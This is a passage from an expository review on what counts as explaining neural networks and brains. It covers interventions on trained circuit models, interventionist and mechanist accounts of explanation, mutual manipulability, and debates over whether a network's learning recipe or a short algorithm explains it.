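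They first show why recordings alone may not be enough. Suppose area A switches on in 75% of trials and always switches on area B. In a second brain, A and B each have an independent input that arrives in half of the trials, and whichever area switches on also activates the other. Both areas are again on in 75% of trials and off in the rest, so no amount of recording A and B can distinguish the two brains. But if an experimenter silences B, A still switches on in 75% of trials in the first brain and in only 50% in the second.

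The researchers built two simulated circuits of 500 neurons each that differed in this way, and trained networks to imitate their ordinary activity. One kind of network had a standard design, and the other had four constraints from biology: each neuron could only excite or only inhibit others (Dale's law), inhibitory neurons could not reach other areas, connections between areas were sparse, and neurons communicated in all-or-nothing spikes. The table shows how far each network's activity was from its circuit's when the researchers simulated activating or silencing area B. Lower numbers are better.

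| Network | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| all four constraints | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| without Dale's law | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| without local inhibition | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| without sparse connections | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| without spikes | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| standard design | 1.15 | 1.22 |

On ordinary trials, all six networks scored between 0.16 and 0.20, and the standard design did slightly better than the others. Dale's law and local inhibition helped most. The figure of 1.37 for the network without sparse connections varied too much between training runs to be reliable. The constrained network's predictions of how often area A would respond were off by 7 percentage points on average, and the standard network's were off by 48.5.

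Dale's law and local inhibition probably helped because they concern the cells that the light targets. To silence an area, experimenters often activate its inhibitory neurons. If a network's inhibitory neurons wrongly inhibit another area, the simulated light will suppress that area too.

The improvement was smaller for real mice. The mice had learned to lick for water after something touched a whisker, and experimenters had silenced one of six brain areas at different moments. The networks had learned only from trials without silencing. The constrained network mispredicted the change in licking by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the standard design. The standard design again fitted the ordinary recordings better. The constrained network predicted the effects of silencing well in three areas and underestimated them in the other three.

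### Similar activity and similar responses

Neuroscientists usually compare networks with brains by their activity. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari examine two common methods for networks that recognise objects. Representational similarity analysis tests whether pairs of pictures that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain. Linear mapping predicts each biological neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Different versions of the first method can rank the same networks differently, and both methods may rely on activity that plays no part in recognising the object. A close match in activity can therefore be misleading. Of the mouse networks, the one that best matched ordinary activity was worse at predicting the effect of an intervention.

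Grujičić and Illari therefore consider two studies that add an intervention, broadly defined. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design pictures that would activate chosen neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The pictures worked, often pushing neurons above their usual maximum activity. This success at controlling neurons doesn't reveal what they contribute to recognising objects, and activity above the normal range may not reflect how they ordinarily work.

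In 2022, Sexton and Love did something close to activation patching between a brain and a network. They translated brain recordings into the activations of one layer, replaced the layer's own activations with them, and checked whether the network still recognised the object. This tests whether the recordings contain the information that the network's later layers need. But they only observed the brain, so the test can't show that the brain uses the same information.

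The two studies also match brains and networks differently. Bashivan and colleagues paired early layers with early visual areas and later layers with later ones, as in most earlier work. Sexton and Love found that every visual area they tested corresponded best to the network's late layers. Grujičić and Illari conclude that such work has improved prediction and control but has not yet explained how the brain recognises objects. They suggest deciding which layer should correspond to which brain area before building the network. Sourmpis and colleagues did something similar by assigning every unit to a recorded neuron before training. Their standard design used the same assignment but still predicted the interventions less well.

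## Is knowing the effect of every intervention the same as understanding?

Experimenters can use a model to predict what happens when they silence part of a mouse's brain and still be unsure how that part works. A computer can calculate the exact effect of any single intervention on an artificial network, but people may still not understand the network. Philosophers and researchers disagree about what else an explanation needs.

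### Answers to "what if" questions

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward set out an influential account of causal explanation, in which explaining something means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Millière and Buckner apply this account to language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. A variable X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the description stays fixed.

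Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which variables the description includes. If we describe the toy network by x1, x2 and y alone, x1 is a direct cause of y. If we add the hidden units h1 and h2, x1 is no longer a direct cause, because changing it doesn't affect y when h1 and h2 are held fixed. Both descriptions are correct, and the definition of a direct cause doesn't make either one the better explanation.

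A network's full list of weights meets Woodward's condition too easily, since we can compute the answer to every "what if" question from it without understanding the network. Even for the toy network, correct answers aren't enough. Suppose someone prints its output for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9, with neither hidden unit zeroed, with each one zeroed, and with both zeroed. All 400 entries are right, but a reader who has only memorised them can't say what happens on (12, 4). The network's three equations cover that case too, and they are short enough to keep in mind. A language model's weights also cover every input, but there are too many of them for anyone to keep in mind.

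The usual response is to require a simpler model that still gives the right answers, as causal abstraction does. But a shorter description isn't always easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression, but note that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. A simpler model also has to leave some questions unanswered. For example, "the output is the distance between the inputs" lets us predict the effect of any change to x1 and x2, but not the effect of zeroing h1. Woodward's definition can't determine which questions we can leave unanswered, because that depends on what we want to explain.

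Some philosophers would reject the demand for simplicity. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, describe a view on which a model can explain something that people barely understand. On this view, the weights would be an explanation that nobody has yet grasped. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, similarly separates explanation from understanding. The quality of an explanation depends on how it relates to the facts, while understanding is something a person or a scientific field achieves. Thompson quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding", so the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good or whether anyone understands it.

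The dispute over whether a network's weights count as an explanation is partly about what "explanation" means. Under either meaning, someone who understands the network can often predict what it will do without running it, which someone who has only the weights cannot do.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Craver belongs to the mechanists, a school of philosophers who require more of an explanation than correct answers. They think it must describe the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts work together to produce the behaviour. For the toy network, an explanation must cover what h1 and h2 measure and how the output combines them, not just that the network computes a distance.

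Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend this standard for AI in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They think researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by combining several methods until they know how the whole system is organised. Methods that explain one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the part of a picture that mattered most, don't add up to that knowledge.

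One example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered, but not why the model relied on it. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new pictures. This is a good argument for looking inside the model, but a weaker one for explaining the whole model, since one fact about a few units was enough to explain the mistake.

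### Changing a whole and changing its parts

Mechanists need a way to tell which parts belong to a mechanism. For example, a car's radio is part of the car but not part of how it moves. Under Craver's test, called mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism of some behaviour if changing the part can change the behaviour and changing the behaviour can change the part. A neuroscientist might silence a brain region and see the subject fail at a task, then have the subject perform the task normally and see the region become active.

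The combination is useful for artificial networks because either half alone can mislead. The table shows both halves applied to three units: h1, h3, which always outputs 10, and p from an earlier example, which copies the input but has no effect on the output.

| Unit | Does it change when the input changes? | Does the output change when we change it? |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | yes |
| h3 | no | yes |
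| p | yes | no |

A probe would find information about the input in p, and ablation would make h3 look essential, but only h1 passes both halves of the test. Passing doesn't show what h1 computes, however. The test identifies the parts of a mechanism, and a mechanist also wants to know what those parts do and how they are organised.

*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that the test is incoherent as Craver stated it. Craver uses Woodward's definition of an intervention, under which an intervention on X may affect Y only through X. The paper's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched, because certain cells release potassium and lose pressure. Blocking the release, an ordinary experiment on a part, stops the folding. For the other half of the test, the experimenter touches the plant and sees the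 cells release potassium. But the folding consists of what these cells and their neighbours do, so nothing can change the folding without changing some of them. The touch therefore doesn't affect the cells by first making the leaves fold, as Woodward's definition would require.

The experimenter therefore cannot intervene on the whole separately from its parts, so no part ever passes the test under Woodward's definition. Relaxing the definition so that parts can pass would make the folding a cause of the cell activity that makes it up, which most mechanists find unacceptable. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest treating the failure as evidence, because when every attempt to change the whole also changes some part directly, the best explanation may be that the part helps to make up the whole.

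Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that wholes and their parts don't cause one another, and redescribe the experiments as ordinary causal ones. For example, a roundworm backs away when we tap it on the head. The tap is an input and the movement is an output, and neither is the whole mechanism. In one experiment, we tap the worm and measure a neuron. In the other, we change the neuron and measure the movement. The revised test requires the two experiments to match. A neuron is part of the mechanism because it lies on a causal path between the tap and the movement.

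In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini deny that the revision keeps the spirit of the original while removing the confusion. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* grants that the revision removes the incoherence, but objects that it does so only by turning the relation between part and whole into ordinary causation along a path.

People who study artificial networks can accept that drawback, because they look for a path from input to output in a circuit. On the revised view, h1 belongs to the mechanism that measures distance, but h3 does not, because no path leads to it from the inputs, even though the mechanism fails without it. It also seems right to exclude the region Nif from the songbirds' song circuit, if its signals only keep that circuit working.

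The original objection still matters when researchers talk about features and units together. If a feature is a direction in the activations, adding to the feature is the same event as changing the activations of many units, so nobody can change the feature while holding all those units fixed. A steering experiment therefore can't show that the feature, rather than the units, produced the effect, though it can show that describing the change as one feature is simpler and predicts what happens next.

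### The recipe and the result

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone will find a short description of what a capable trained network does. They propose describing how it came about instead, through its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule (how training adjusts the weights). Each can be written in a few equations. People who know them can build variants, predict some of what will go wrong in training and apply the same ideas to new problems, which they could not do with only a list of the weights.

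They think neuroscientists should likewise study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. A human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, and a brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which leaves about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. That is too little to specify each connection, but genes can specify rules for growth and learning, and those rules may be short enough to understand.

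Many neuroscientists hope for something in between, and cite the physics of gases. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough for accurate predictions. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison fails because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique, with a history that goes back to the animal's birth.

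Lillicrap and Kording's argument has a gap concerning training data. The recipe for an image classifier includes its training photographs, and *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the possibility that any account of vision must include all of ImageNet. They admit that nobody can communicate the data, but they hope to understand how learning turns data into a working network without understanding everything the data contain.

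A recipe also doesn't explain what most people in this field want explained, such as why a particular network chose the wrong name when given a particular sentence. It explains things like what would have happened with another objective. Two networks made from the same recipe can differ in their individual units. Millière and Buckner hold that a language model's objective, architecture and size don't reveal what produces its performance.

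The most direct reply to Lillicrap and Kording is to produce the short descriptions they doubted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite cases where networks learned genuine algorithms, including one that Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023. They had trained a small transformer to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles with rules from trigonometry, such as

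cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

Nobody programmed this method, and it can be stated in a few lines. That is still consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's view, because they expect short descriptions wherever the task is simple, and adding remainders is a very simple task.

The circuit for Mary and John is a better test, because GPT-2 learned from ordinary text. Hu and colleagues report that the algorithms in such circuits stay fairly stable during training and across model sizes, even when different heads carry them out. We would hope to see this if the algorithm is the right thing to describe. Still, the Mary and John circuit covers one kind of sentence and does not account for most of the model's mistakes. A million short explanations of single behaviours might all be true and together be too long for anyone to read. The recovered circuits show that parts of a large network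 can have short descriptions, which is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's argument because that argument is about the whole network.

Thompson instead replies that what scientists find intelligible changes as they develop new concepts and tools, so a description that seems unintelligible to one generation may be usable by the next. The true explanation may also be complicated, and a preference for short ones could lead researchers away from it.

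### A mechanism and a model of one

Some researchers call neural networks mechanistic models of the brain, a phrase that can be confusing. A network is trivially the mechanism of its own behaviour, but the separate claim that it also shows how a brain works needs evidence about the brain.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give the example of networks that predict how proteins fold. We could learn everything about how such a network reaches its predictions without learning how a protein folds, because its layers don't correspond to anything in the cell or in the physics of folding. Even a network made to imitate a single brain cell can fail to show how the cell works. A seven-layer network accurately reproduced the responses of a detailed model of such a cell, but its layers don't correspond to seven stages in the cell.

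Cao and Yamins start from a rule that Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2011. Under this rule, a model explains a mechanism if its variables correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities and organisation, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations. Cao and Yamins add two conditions, one of which is that the model must be runnable. Unlike a diagram of boxes and arrows, a runnable model takes in new inputs of the kind the brain receives and produces the behaviour.

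The other condition limits how freely researchers may match the model to the brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so neuroscientists already need some way to match one monkey with another. In the higher visual areas, they often predict a neuron in monkey T from a weighted sum of neurons in monkey S:

response in T ≈ a₁ × (first neuron in S) + a₂ × (second neuron in S) + …

Cao and Yamins allow the same kind of match between a network and a monkey as between two monkeys, and nothing more flexible. This is a principled answer to the worry that a flexible enough alignment fits anything, because the limit on legitimate flexibility comes from comparing animals. They think that some networks trained to recognise objects roughly meet this standard. These networks' predictions of activity in a late visual area had a correlation of about 0.7 with the recordings, compared with about 0.8 between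 two monkeys, although the second figure came from unpublished work.

That evidence concerns activity, but the rule also requires causal relations to match. The networks trained on mouse recordings showed that a close match in activity doesn't guarantee correct predictions about silencing. Colaço and colleagues add that Sexton and Love's results are evidence against matching successive layers to successive brain areas. Cao and Yamins defend the standard more firmly than any particular network. They accept that existing networks are imperfect models and expect better ones to need changes, such as connections that run backwards.

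They also doubt that a short algorithm with readily interpretable steps exists between neurons and behaviour. They think a runnable model can explain a brain mechanistically without such an algorithm. Their expectations about what we can find are close to Lillicrap and Kording's, but they are more willing to call such a model an explanation of the brain's mechanism.

### Does machine learning inherit neuroscience's problems?

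In *Trading places* (The Transmitter, 2026), the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman argues that neuroscience and machine learning have been exchanging goals. Neuroscientists increasingly build models that predict recordings, while machine-learning researchers try to explain circuits. Gershman doubts that either group will reach understanding this way.

The essay's main example is L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use patients' headaches to predict their relief. But if they take a painkiller, the headaches stop while the relief continues, so the prediction fails. A prediction based on dopamine would still hold. Gershman accepts that causal explanations are the predictions that hold up under intervention, but adds that researchers must measure and change a system's components to find out which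 predictions those are.

Machine-learning researchers can intervene on any unit in an artificial neural network, but Gershman expects them to face the same difficulties as neuroscientists. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed grows exponentially with the number of units. An intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of the network. A low-dimensional summary of a network's activity can fit the data used to make it but fail on a different kind of data.

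These problems are real, but they don't justify such a strong conclusion. Worst-case results don't establish how hard trained networks are to interpret. Researchers also found several of the errors through checks that are impossible in brains, such as replacing a whole layer's state or repeating an analysis on random weights. Machine learning researchers have repeated neuroscience's mistakes, but they have much better ways to catch them. Gershman, too, values the exchange between the fields, mainly because it reveals the limits of their tools.

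Hu and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Neuroscientists made progress by splitting vague questions into precise ones. Besides a general warning that results depend on how researchers measure, the paper offers five principles for doing the same with networks. First, researchers should treat their choice of unit, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. Second, they should distinguish information that is present from information the network uses. Third, they should distinguish whether a part matters from what it does, and fourth, what the parts do from how they depend on one another. Fifth, they should check what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, choose a different level of description. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features but much the same larger region of activation space.

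The toy network shows why what each part does is a separate question from how the parts combine. A second network could have the same hidden units but output the larger of h1 and h2 instead of their sum. One of the two units is always zero on ordinary inputs, so both networks give the same output for every input. They also give the same output when we zero either unit.

| Run on (5, 2) | Output is the sum | Output is the larger |
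|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 3 | 3 |
| h1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 set to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| h2 set to 4 | 7 | 4 |

A researcher could know exactly what h1 and h2 measure and still not know how the output combines them. Only the last intervention distinguishes the networks, and it creates a state that no input produces. The difference matters to someone who plans to edit the network, but not to someone who only wants to know how it behaves in ordinary use.

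The principles help with Gershman's worry about crediting a function to the wrong place, since that mistake usually comes from treating a part that affects the function as the part that performs it. They don't reduce the number of experiments needed or show when an explanation is complete.

### Explanations that networks may already contain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the internal steps of a network that generalises already amount to an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. To handle new cases well, a network must have picked up regularities in its training data, and these make a short description possible. For example, we can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions with an equation and a starting point.

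This lets them define faithfulness more strictly than matching outputs. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. Suppose someone says that the toy network finds the larger input, finds the smaller one and subtracts. This explanation always gives the right output, but it describes the wrong mechanism, because on (5, 2) its steps produce 5 and 2, while the hidden units are 3 and 0.

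However, a complete copy of the network also passes this test, so faithfulness has the same weakness as Woodward's condition. People must also be able to understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has only one ideal explanation of this kind. A network does perform one definite computation, but when Méloux and colleagues searched tiny networks, they found many simplified descriptions of the same network that passed the usual tests.

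Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism, and they think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. The existence of regularities doesn't prove the principle, because a network could rely on regularities that are too numerous or too strange for anyone to follow.

The conjecture conflicts with Lillicrap and Kording's view less than it first appears to, because it concerns how networks handle new cases, while much of what they consider incompressible is a store of particular facts, such as that clowns often hold balloons. An explanation could describe how a network looks up such facts without listing them. Recognising a balloon in a new photograph is a harder case for the conjecture, because it requires generalisation, which may depend on thousands of small regularities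 in colour, shape and setting that no short description covers.
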